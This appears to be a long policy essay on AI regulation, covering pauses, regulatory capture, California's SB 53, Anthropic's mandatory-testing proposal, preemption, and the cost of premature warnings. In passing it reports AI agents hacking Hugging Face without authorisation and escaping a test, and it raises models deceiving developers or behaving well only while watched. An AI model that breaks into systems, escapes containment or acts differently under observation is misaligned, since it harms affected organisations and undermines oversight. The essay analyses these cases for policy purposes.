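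Some supporters of regulation also worry about capture. In the discussion below Tabarrok's post, Daniel Kokotajlo recalled calling it the most likely outcome. He feared a "selective pause" that would spare the big companies that most needed to stop, and said disillusionment about this was part of why he left OpenAI. He wanted companies to report publicly on the abilities of their internal systems, so that nobody could run a secret project. He also thought a simple pause would be harder to corrupt than a complicated rule. On this view, capture is a stronger objection to licensing and detailed testing than to disclosure or a complete halt. Signs of capture would include exemptions that match the leading companies' existing practices and penalties that fall mostly on small developers.

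### Development moving elsewhere

If one country restricts AI, researchers and investment may move to countries that are less careful. In the third LessWrong story, a hit film about an AI catastrophe frightens the United States into shutting down its AI companies. Some researchers leave for India and Australia, and work continues there and in China. Within one to four years the world is back where it started, except that the leading developers are now in countries less concerned about safety.

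Belrose expected a Western pause to create illegal laboratories that rented hardware abroad, while other governments invested heavily to get ahead. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) describes a similar problem between companies. He argues that a developer needs a lead over its rivals to monitor carefully or delay a release. If the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says this does not affect his views.

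Chinese developers are only months behind American ones, so a long pause in the United States alone could let China take the lead. Chinese developers might also slow down, because they learn from American developers' published ideas and products, but nobody knows how much of their speed depends on this. Companies cannot always avoid a rule by moving abroad, since the EU's AI Act, for example, applies to any developer that sells in the EU.

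Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that removing safeguards to win a race does not make a country safer, because a race without them endangers everyone. Whether that answers the objection depends on the size of the danger. Suppose two countries each own ten units of wealth and can either build powerful AI or hold back. Building costs one unit, and a country that builds alone takes everything the other has. If either builds, there is a chance *p* that both lose everything.

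| Chance of catastrophe if either country builds | Best choice for each country |
|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build, whatever the other does |
| 45–90% | Do the same as the other |
| Above 90% | Hold back, whatever the other does |

The boundaries depend on invented payoffs, but the pattern is useful. If the danger is small, a country that holds back alone loses. If the danger is in the middle range, each country would keep an agreement as long as it trusted the other to keep it. Persuading governments that the risk is high could therefore make a joint pause possible, even though each wants to win.

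Belrose thought that governments were unlikely to agree on the danger, and that each would be tempted to refuse a treaty or cheat on it. When readers described a national pause as a temporary step towards international rules, Belrose answered that they could not assume those rules would follow. Where researchers moved after a rule took effect, and where companies put their largest training runs, would show whether the rule had pushed AI work abroad.

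### A jump when a pause ends

Chips could keep improving during a pause on training. Belrose notes that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause, and developers could use the whole improvement as soon as the pause ended. New ideas for algorithms could also accumulate during the pause. The table combines the hardware trend with Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate for algorithms, and assumes that the pause slows neither.

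| Length of pause | Growth from better hardware | Growth from hardware and algorithms together |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.15 times | 1.8 times |
| 2 years | 1.7 times | 11 times |
| 10 years | 16 times | 165,000 times |

The last column is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because researchers need large training runs to test many of their ideas, and chipmakers would invest less if their biggest customers stopped buying. AI would also have improved during those years without a pause. The objection is that a pause would replace steady progress, which lets developers find and fix faults as they appear, with a sudden leap. Belrose attributed almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment to such leaps. Governments could raise the limit on training in stages, but Belrose expected politics to make the end of a pause rushed or haphazard.

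Nuclear weapons provide a precedent. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958, but their designers kept working. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and within two months exploded the most powerful bomb ever tested. Genetic engineering provides a more encouraging precedent. Biologists halted some experiments in 1974, agreed on safeguards at a conference the next year, and resumed without a disaster.

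Belrose also argued that a pause would harm alignment research because researchers would have nothing stronger than GPT-4 to study. Later events support this argument against pausing in 2023, since researchers could not have learned from the Hugging Face breach if nobody had built agents able to carry it out. The argument is weaker in late 2026 because researchers could spend a pause studying models that already show the behaviour they worry about.

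During a pause, observers could look for the build-up by tracking how many advanced chips companies buy and whether they still run small experiments on new training methods.

### Power in the state or a few companies

Enforcement gets harder as computing gets cheaper. If a treaty raised the price of chips tenfold, improvements at the rate Belrose cites would cancel the increase in about eight years. More people could then afford to train a forbidden model, and governments would have to monitor more people. Belrose believes a worldwide pause would need enforcement strong enough to create an unacceptable risk of permanent global tyranny, and would oppose one even if every country agreed to it.

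The same fear came up in November 2026, when Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called for a pause in frontier training. Constantin (2026) reports in *DealBook AGI panel* that another panellist, the entrepreneur Max Hodak, said a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". In a passage from the newsletter Stratechery, which the blogger Manton Reece (2026) quotes with some reservations, the writer would "rather roll the dice" than accept even national regulation of intelligence.

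These warnings apply more to a long ban than to a short pause. Frontier training takes large data centres full of chips that only a few companies can make. Inspectors could monitor those sites much as the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear plants, without watching private citizens. Monitoring data centres would no longer be enough once ordinary computers could train dangerous models. If monitoring gradually spread from data centres to personal computers, that would be an obvious sign that the feared surveillance was developing.

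If only a few companies can obtain a license, licensing concentrates power in those companies. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) answered proposals for strict standards on frontier models by calling for openness and broad consultation, so that the response could change as people learned more.

But AI can concentrate power without any such rules. In the discussion of Tabarrok's post, Wei Dai, whose parents lived under totalitarianism, said that AGI itself made such a regime more likely, and he supported a pause partly to gain time to prevent one. Kokotajlo thought some kinds of regulation would make totalitarianism less likely. The state can also intervene without a licensing law, as the US government did in 2026 when it barred foreigners from using Anthropic's models.

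### Whether a flawed rule beats none

Tabarrok argues that governments neglect dangers that lie beyond their borders or the next election. A reader, cousin_it, replied that companies care only about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that owners have reasons to look ahead. For example, a farmer about to retire won't exhaust the soil, because that would lower the farm's price. The example works less well for extinction, which investors may ignore because nobody would be left to buy their shares.

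Kokotajlo's objection was more basic. He wrote that supporters of regulation know it often misfires, but "worlds that don't regulate AGI are even more doomed". He compared regulation to operating on a patient who will probably die without surgery. The AI researcher Richard Ngo distrusted this reasoning. He thought rules strict enough to satisfy people with a p(doom) above 80% would themselves have a significant chance of causing a catastrophe, either through totalitarianism or because governments would be worse at alignment than companies. He doubted that people with a p(doom) of 10% could remain natural allies of the group above 80%.

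A simple calculation shows how the two groups could split over the same rule. Suppose that the rule would halve the risk if it worked, and that someone in each group estimates how bad things would be if it backfired:

| Risk with no rule | Risk if the rule works | Risk if it backfires | Chance of working that justifies the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 90% | Over 20% |
| 10% | 5% | 20% | Over 67% |

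The first person has much to gain and little left to lose, so even a rule that will probably fail is worth trying. The second person needs good reason to think the rule will work before supporting it. Either can hold their view without being careless or naive.

In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2025) finds it puzzling that writers who want targeted laws against AI catastrophes oppose such laws when legislators propose them. His argument is strongest for a narrow bill that legislators can later amend. It is weaker for an open-ended ban, where a mistake could do much more damage.

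Aviation shows that a regulator can have serious faults and still be worth having. Even after the 737 MAX crashes, few people would prefer to fly without safety regulation. But engineers largely agree on what makes an aircraft safe, and investigators can learn from each crash. AI regulators have no similar agreement to rely on, and they might not get a chance to correct their mistakes after a catastrophe.

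### Grace's case for risking too much regulation

Grace thinks many people around her worry about the wrong error. She considers stopping dangerous AI soon far more important than avoiding an excessive stop, and calls the stakes of over-regulation "minuscule" in comparison. She also sees little risk that a stop would last an extremely long time, because people will not forget about the technology if it is so valuable. She compares the opposite view to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never being warm again. She adds that involving the public is not very dangerous, although some of her colleagues treat public opinion as wildly unpredictable.

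Grace's comparison of the stakes is persuasive to someone who expects a high chance of extinction or gives great weight to future generations. It is less persuasive to someone who counts only living people and puts the risk at 5%, because delay also leads to deaths. Grace also treats over-regulation only as lost time. Displacement, a sudden jump and concentrated power could each raise the risk of catastrophe, so anyone who expects them cannot count them as mere delay. Her argument therefore works best for a rule that covers all the leading developers and has a workable way to end.

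The historical evidence for her claim about restarting is mixed. Biologists soon lifted the 1974 halt on genetic engineering, and the US government ended its 2014 pause on funding certain risky virus experiments after three years. Bans on human cloning, by contrast, have lasted for decades. AI has far more commercial value than cloning, which makes a permanent stop less likely. But if a law let development resume only after someone proved that advanced AI was safe, the stop could last indefinitely, because a capable model might behave well only while being watched.

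The LessWrong user wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, gives an economic reason to doubt Grace. The post argues that rapid progress depends on investment, which depends on momentum, so a pause would probably bring an "AI winter" that would be hard to recover from. This weakens the argument that progress would jump when a pause ends. If investors lose interest, chips improve more slowly and nobody rushes to use them. If investors stay eager, development can restart quickly, but the jump could be large. A pause could cause some of each problem but is unlikely to cause both in full.

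### What nuclear power can and cannot show

Nuclear power is the usual example of safety rules that did lasting harm. Building reactors is still legal in the United States, but the country's nuclear capacity has hardly grown since 1990, partly because regulators kept adding requirements. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut its oldest reactors for what was meant to be three months. They never restarted, and the country closed its last three reactors in April 2023. In the meantime, it burned more coal than it would have with the reactors running, and pollution from coal kills people even when plants operate normally.

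These events count against Grace's view in two ways. A short stop became permanent in one country, although the technology was useful and well understood, and over-regulation caused deaths as well as delay. But the stop did not spread worldwide. Japan, where the accident happened, began restarting reactors in 2015, and China kept building new ones. A national ban on AI could likewise lead one country to give up the technology while others continued.

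Regulation was also only one cause of the decline. American utilities were cancelling reactors before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, because demand for electricity had slowed and borrowing had become expensive. The United States required licences for commercial reactors from the beginning, and companies still built about a hundred of them. The later damage came from requirements that kept getting stricter. That is a reason to make AI rules easy to revise, but not necessarily to introduce them later.

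Tabarrok draws a different lesson from the fact that governments restricted civilian nuclear power while racing to build nuclear weapons. AI rules that exempted the military could repeat this pattern and would leave some of the most dangerous development unregulated.

Nobody can judge how dangerous AI is from the nuclear record. A reactor accident can ruin a region but cannot kill everyone, which limited the harm that strict nuclear rules could prevent. If AI could cause extinction, strict rules might be justified even if they meant losing decades of benefits. A country that gave up advanced AI might also fall under the power of rivals that kept it, a risk Germany did not face when it gave up its reactors. That risk makes a permanent worldwide stop less likely than the German example suggests, and displacement more likely.

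## Rules meant to be useful whether AI comes soon or late

Legislators can't wait for forecasters to agree, so some policy specialists look for measures that people can support whatever date they expect. By March 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who then led its policy work, had come to expect powerful AI within the new presidential term, but he worried about basing policy on that forecast. In *What if the timelines are correct?* (Clark, 2025), he sorted possible measures by whether anyone would regret them if the forecast turned out to be wrong.

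### Clark's two lists

Clark had already advocated four measures that he considered useful whether powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040:

- outside organisations able to measure and evaluate AI models
- government monitoring of AI's effects on the economy
- investment in chip factories and electricity generation
- better security at frontier companies

He thought these would "almost certainly not" be enough if powerful AI arrived in late 2026 or 2027. People who expected that might want to go further, but they would be making bets:

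| Bet on a short timeline | What it might achieve | Cost if AI comes later |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme security at frontier companies | Fewer thefts by hackers and insiders | Slower progress and miserable staff, after which companies may abandon the measures |
| Mandatory testing by outsiders before release | A check on imminent dangers | Friction in development and a political backlash like the one over SB 1047 |
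| Loud warnings and demonstrations of misuse | Policymakers pay attention | People ignore later warnings |

Clark had long preferred the safer kind of policy. *GPT2 five years on* quotes an earlier retrospective in which he recommended backing a few ideas that are "robustly good in all futures". He also warned that "policy is a ratchet", because governments rarely give up powers they have gained.

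The safer list still includes measures that anyone who wants to slow AI down would consider harmful, because more chips and electricity would let developers train more capable models sooner. Outside evaluation and better security are easier for both sides to accept.

A bet can also make sense to someone who doubts the short timeline. Suppose mandatory testing would have a net benefit of 10 if powerful AI came soon and a net harm of 2 if it came late. Testing is then worthwhile to anyone who thinks the chance of early arrival is above 2/12, or about 17%. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* recommends that, because experts disagree, most people spread their forecasts over a wide range of dates. Someone who does so will support some of Clark's bets, if the harm from being wrong is small enough.

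### What the transparency laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all cover developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and put the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest proposals failed while modest ones that resembled industry practice became law.

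Large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The Illinois General Assembly defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. California and New York use essentially the same definition.

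Developers must also report critical safety incidents. In California they have 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to McGuireWoods (2025). New York allows 72 hours. California also requires large developers to send the state a quarterly summary of any catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, according to the National Law Review. This duty matters most to people who expect AI to speed up AI research, because that work happens inside companies, often before a model's release.

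The penalties are small for companies of this size. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, less than a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue takes in every hour. New York and Illinois can seek the same for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Members of the public cannot sue a company for breaking SB 53.

SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The final text covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company who noticed a danger might have to rely on weaker, general protections.

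Illinois goes further by requiring an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any state, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The act takes effect in January 2027, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the audits don't start until January 2028. Wilson Sonsini adds that auditors will see the unredacted versions of what a company publishes. They will judge whether the company has complied with the law's requirements for its framework, not whether its models are safe.

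### What SB 53 has revealed so far

SB 53, the only one of the three already in force, missed the most alarming incident of its first year. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the state said that the breach did not meet the law's threshold for reporting, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The definition covers four situations:

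- Someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and somebody dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

The breach injured nobody, and the agents had rarely seemed intent on deceiving people. Even if the incident had qualified, the 15-day limit would have given OpenAI until 4 August to report it, 19 days after Hugging Face told the public.

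Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047 instead. That bill might have covered the breach, because its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). At the end of November, companies were still deciding for themselves how, when and what to report after such incidents, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

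OpenAI's compliance with California's SB 53 is also disputed. In May 2026 the company published the framework the law requires, in which it promised to rate each new model from one to three in four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, found no such ratings for any of OpenAI's major releases after that date, including GPT-6 Astra. It alleges at least three violations (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

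OpenAI says it is "confident" that it has complied. It did assess the models under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project points out that this framework has no assessment for loss of control. The omission is serious because OpenAI's agents had just escaped from a test.

The accusation shows one way SB 53 works. OpenAI had to put a promise in writing, and outsiders could compare it with what the company published. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune that companies choose their own rules and must then follow them. But this also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is harder to break than a precise one.

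In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) presents California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policies. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and the state checks their claims. Ziosi concludes that California still needs better evaluators, fuller information on serious incidents and a response to AI that automates its own development. The public can't yet judge what the incident reports contain, because the state won't publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. So far, the law has made companies' promises easier to check, but there is little evidence that it has made their models safer.

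### Agreeing on a trigger in advance

A trigger-based rule is meant to set requirements before anyone knows when they will be needed. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy who later joined Anthropic, explained the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer or government promises that if a model gains a specified dangerous ability, then specified protections must be in place. People with long timelines can accept the promise because they expect years to pass before it becomes much of a burden, while people with short timelines get a limit that is ready when a model gains that ability.

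Karnofsky's main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. For a biological weapon, a rule could work like this:

1. The developer regularly gives each new model a cheap test, such as questions that normally require expert knowledge. If the model does badly, work continues as usual.
2. If it does well, evaluators run a more expensive trial. People with no training attempt harmless laboratory tasks that resemble steps in making a weapon, some with the model's help and some with only a search engine.
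3. If the model's help raises the novices' success rate above an agreed level, the trigger is met.
4. The developer must then show that users cannot easily obtain this help and that thieves cannot easily steal the model. Until it can, it may not release the model, and it may have to stop training more capable ones.

The trigger has to come well before the danger. If a developer runs the test every three months and needs six months to build the protections, the trigger must come at least nine months before the ability becomes dangerous. If AI progress then doubles in speed, that margin shrinks to four and a half months, and the developer would have to lower the trigger, test more often or prepare the protections in advance.

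Deciding whether a model has met the trigger is harder. Companies usually write and apply their own triggers, even though meeting one may delay a profitable product. SB 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use but lets them choose those thresholds. Test results can be ambiguous even when everyone is honest, as METR's doubts about Anthropic's July models showed.

A clear result does not guarantee a strong response. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cyberattacks, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, and released it. That may have been reasonable if the safeguards were good enough, but OpenAI itself judged how capable the model was, whether the safeguards were adequate and whether to release it. Giving the decision to someone else creates other problems. An evaluator that a developer hires may be lenient to keep the customer, a government agency may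 lack expertise or play favourites, and a court may take too long.

### Anthropic's proposal for mandatory testing

In June 2026, 15 months after Clark had called mandatory testing a bet on short timelines, Anthropic proposed it. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by the company's chief executive, compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass inspection before they can carry passengers. He wanted qualified outsiders to test the models for four dangers:

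- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control of AI systems
- automated AI research that could make the other three worse

The government would be able to block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas.

Amodei called the accompanying document a legislative proposal, but it contains recommendations and options rather than the text of a bill. Anthropic (2026) named it the Advanced AI Framework. It asks for considerably more than SB 53 does:

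| | SB 53 | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used in training | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| Companies with the main duties | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $500 million in yearly AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year spent on AI research |
| Outside evaluation | Not required | Regular, starting within six months of enactment |
| Overall risk reports | Quarterly summaries of internal-use risks, sent to the state | Public reports at least every six months |
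| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Rise with global revenue and repeated violations |
| Power to stop a release | None | Yes, with a choice of methods |

The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory that had hardly any revenue. Evaluators would see the unredacted risk report, work with the company's most capable models and publish their own view. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random.

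A government agency could step in if a company failed to complete the required reports, or if its evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or got too little time or access. It could also step in if the company or the evaluator found that a released model posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. The agency could fine the company, bar further releases until it corrected the problem and, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. One option would let the agency do this only by going to court. Another would forbid it from acting on its own assessment of the risk, which would leave the decision largely to the evaluators.

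OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the evaluator in that plan cannot block a release, and policymakers would have to build most of the institutions the plan needs. Anthropic's plan has the same difficulty, since the company acknowledges that no mature network of independent evaluators exists.

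The framework is also weakest where short-timeline advocates are most worried. Its risk reports must cover models that a company uses only internally, but the power to block applies to deployment, not training. A company could use a dangerous model to build a stronger one before the next report was due. The framework's list of critical incidents closely follows SB 53's, though theft of a model's weights counts even if it causes no injury. The list probably would not have covered the breach at Hugging Face a month later.

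Amodei's essay is also firmer than the framework. It says the government should block unsafe models, while the framework says policymakers "could begin with a lighter-touch model" and strengthen it later. Both positions may be sincere, but a legislature could adopt the lighter version and never strengthen it.

### Why Amodei waited until 2026

Amodei explains why Anthropic did not seek such a law earlier. In 2023 and 2024, the company already thought that AI might help someone make a biological weapon or itself become dangerous, but it did not know what form these risks would take or how best to test for them and reduce them. A law written then might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the worst dangers.

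Amodei says Anthropic learned from its own voluntary safety policy that a fixed list of requirements for future models could miss some of the biggest risks, while requirements that mattered little took up 95% of the work. A law is much harder to rewrite than a company policy, which is why he had mixed feelings about SB 1047. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, which he says were "not enough" but seemed to be all that was possible.

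By June 2026, he thought, Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity, and policymakers had become more willing to act. He thought biological risks might soon follow, and that serious risks from autonomous AI might come not long after. The Mythos case is strong evidence for testing models' hacking abilities. His proposal would also require testing for loss of control, and the case is weaker evidence that anyone now knows how to do that.

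Waiting also had a downside. Amodei writes that powerful AI is likely if current trends continue for "only a year or two longer". The table assumes that his median was 18 months, that a federal law takes two years to pass, and that outside evaluation starts six months later. It uses the same constant-chance formula as before to compare a law begun in June 2024 with one begun in June 2026, as seen from June 2026.

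| Median time to powerful AI | Law begun in 2024 is in time | Law begun in 2026 is in time | How much more effective the later law must be to justify the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 79% | 31% | 2.5 times |
| 5 years | 93% | 71% | 1.3 times |
| 20 years | 98% | 92% | 1.07 times |

With a 20-year median, even a small improvement in the law justifies waiting two years, but on Amodei's timeline the later law must be two and a half times as effective as the earlier one. A gain that large is possible if the earlier law would have missed its target almost completely. However, legislators could also have passed a simple law in 2024 and left an agency to update the tests.

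His argument is more convincing about the details of the tests than about the institutions that run them. Governments could have paid for independent evaluators in 2024 without knowing which dangers would appear first. Funding such evaluators was the first item on Clark's own list of measures worth taking on any timeline.

### Whether the proposal serves Anthropic

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. The company does have money at stake. Rozen (2026) reported in *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it made the proposal.

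The charge has some support. Anthropic already publishes risk reports, and METR has reviewed part of one. A law requiring every large developer to do the same would cost Anthropic less than a rival starting from nothing. Buyers might also see a passed test as a government endorsement.

Amodei denies that AI has a marketing problem, and says people are worried because they correctly see that the risks are real. A better answer to the charge of excluding competitors is that the proposal exempts companies below the revenue and spending thresholds, so a small start-up would have no new duties. The rules would also bind Anthropic, which could lose a lot of money if one of its own models failed and its release was blocked.

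Anthropic's lobbying has reportedly been more cautious than the essay. When three senators were close to agreeing on a federal bill, Anthropic objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to halt models by injunction, according to Newsquawk, which cites Punchbowl. Anthropic also pushed for companies to disclose their risks publicly. It may have objected to the injunction power to avoid control, or because it feared arbitrary decisions after the government forced it to withdraw two models that summer. The framework had already proposed limits on the agency's discretion.

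None of this shows what Anthropic's motives are. Legislators can still reduce the risk of favouritism by letting people without ties to frontier companies choose the tests, and by checking whether the thresholds change in ways that favour the largest developers.

### The fight over preemption

Congress could void much of this state legislation through preemption, which is when a federal law or order overrides state laws. Supporters of preemption want companies to follow one national rule instead of 50. Opponents fear that Congress will replace the state rules with weaker ones or none.

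The first major attempt to override state AI laws, a ten-year moratorium in a budget bill, would have put almost nothing in their place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them. He has also urged Congress to override them.

Later proposals offered federal safety rules in exchange for overriding state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the wording could cover all three state frontier AI laws. The Institute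 for Law & AI opposed the draft as written, but thought a version with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

More than 200 state legislators, almost evenly split between the parties, asked Congress to remove the preemption clause, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). They argued that the clause would limit their ability to act while AI was advancing quickly. In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, with mandatory safety frameworks and independent assessment. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called it an improvement but objected that it still overrode state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

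Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws in exchange for stronger federal rules. Their draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block an unsafe model, subject to a challenge in court. By mid-September, the senators had published no text and were still arguing over who would test the models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

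Anthropic opposes any preemption unless the federal law is at least as strong as its own framework. Even then, it wants Congress to override only state rules on the subjects the federal law covers, so that states could still regulate matters such as child safety.

The state laws have survived so far. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue, though the new Congress could produce a federal standard. Trump could still veto a bill that leaves too much power with the states, so each side can probably stop the other from getting everything it wants.

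A temporary preemption of state AI laws looks worse to people who expect dangerous AI sooner. On the earlier figures, dangerous AI has a 65% chance of arriving during a three-year preemption if the median timeline is two years, but only a 10% chance if it is 20 years. Someone with the shorter timeline should accept preemption in exchange for federal rules only if strong federal duties start almost at once. If Congress voided the state laws immediately but took two years to set up federal testing, that person would lose protection when they most wanted it.

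### Whether these rules are enough on a short timeline

People with short timelines have good reason to support these measures. Transparency rules are already in force in one state and cost little. A trigger agreed in advance could save a legislature years of argument after a warning, and testing could identify a dangerous model before outsiders get access to it.

Whether that is enough depends on how dangerous they think AI is. Suppose a testing law has the 31% chance calculated above of coming into force in time, and would halve the risk of catastrophe if it did. It would then lower a 5% risk to about 4.2%, and a 50% risk to about 42%. Someone who starts at 5% might accept that, particularly if AI also brought large benefits, but someone who starts at 50% would still face a large risk.

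Even a law that arrived in time might not halve the risk. If the main danger comes from models that improve AI research inside a company, a check at release comes too late. Amodei allows that the most powerful systems may, "perhaps relatively soon", come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, and would then need stricter measures than he proposes. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that by September he was calling for a slowdown.

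## What a warning costs when the date is wrong

Many of the people who want to slow AI down expect it to become dangerous within a few years. If it takes 15 years instead, their warnings may use up trust that later warnings will need. The argument has four steps:

1. Advocates name a near date or a specific danger, because officials rarely act on a vague one.
2. The date passes without a disaster.
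3. Officials and the public take the next warning less seriously.
4. The danger arrives when few people are still listening.

A member of the AI safety community described this risk in 2023, when leading scientists and chief executives had begun to warn publicly of extinction from AI. The writer suggested that by 2028 AI might have brought many benefits and some ordinary harms but no catastrophe, and the 2023 warnings would look silly. Politicians who had staked their reputations on the first warning would be harder to persuade a second time, even if the danger was much closer by then. One reader replied that AI would keep doing impressive things, so nobody would think the early warnings foolish, and the writer called this a strong counter-argument. Another reader expected years of useful, apparently harmless AI to convince people that it was safe.

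Leicht (2024) argues in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that advocates had already begun to lose credibility when new evidence suggested that current models posed only a limited biological risk. They had used AI-designed pathogens to make the risk vivid. They usually hedged their claims, but the hedges were lost in short meetings and press coverage, so some officials came to think the danger was more urgent than it was.

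Leicht does not name the officials or measure the loss, and the evidence soon changed again. In spring 2025, *Import AI 410* (Clark, 2025) described a test of 322 practical virology questions. Expert virologists with internet access scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. Answering questions is much easier than making a weapon, so the result did not prove the early warnings right. But if Leicht is correct, some officials had started to discount biological warnings only months before the evidence for them grew stronger.

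Clark also imagined how such a warning sounds to a senior policymaker. On a day already filled with a land war, possible inflation and terrorist plots, an earnest young visitor announces that something like a god is coming in two years and may kill everyone. Passing a law would use up the policymaker's political capital, and opponents would scrutinise its effects for years. If the law worked, most people would never know it had prevented a catastrophe. An official who took that risk might remember if the predicted date passed without incident.

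### Acting too early can provoke a backlash

A premature rule can do more damage than a premature warning because people have to follow the rule. In his essay on timelines in *Import AI 405*, Clark listed backlash among the drawbacks of extreme security and mandatory testing. He also thought that someone who dramatised a misuse that never happened would look alarmist, and that describing the misuse might give someone the idea of trying it.

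Forum readers disagreed about what Clark meant. One critic accused Anthropic of opposing regulation because it might slow progress. Another reader thought Clark meant that a safety measure adopted too early could cause a backlash that left worse practices in place at the critical moment. This reading goes a little further than Clark's own words. A third noted that Clark was considering whether to take such actions more seriously despite their downsides, and had not ruled them out.

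Clark was working at OpenAI in 2019 when it raised an early alarm by delaying the full release of its GPT-2 model over fears of misuse. By 2024 anyone could train a comparable model for about $20, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024). Clark drew a lesson from financial trading, where people can be right about what will happen but still have little chance of timing it correctly.

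Whether the chance of a backlash justifies waiting depends on the timeline. Suppose a rule would halve the risk whether adopted now or later, but a later rule would come too late for an early danger. Suppose also that the later rule is certain to pass if nobody tries an early one. Let *p* be the chance that the danger comes early and *q* the chance that, if it comes late, a backlash against the early rule has left no rule in place. The early rule helps with probability *p* and does harm with probability (1 − *p*) × *q*, so it lowers the overall risk compared with waiting if *q* is below *p*/(1 − *p*).

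| Chance that the danger comes early | Highest chance of a backlash at which acting early is still better |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 40% | 67% |
| 50% or more | Any |

Someone who thinks an early danger is unlikely can therefore reject a strict rule over even a small chance of backlash, while someone who expects the danger soon can accept the same rule even if backlash is nearly certain.

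The evidence since the veto of SB 1047 is mixed. Leicht predicted that the bill's opponents would be more effective the next time because they now knew one another and had rehearsed their arguments. In August 2025, AI investors and executives did launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million. But California passed SB 53 within a year of the veto, and New York followed. Both laws are weaker than SB 1047, perhaps because of the backlash or perhaps because legislators would never have accepted more. Many AI companies would also have fought a strict bill whenever it came, because they had money at stake.

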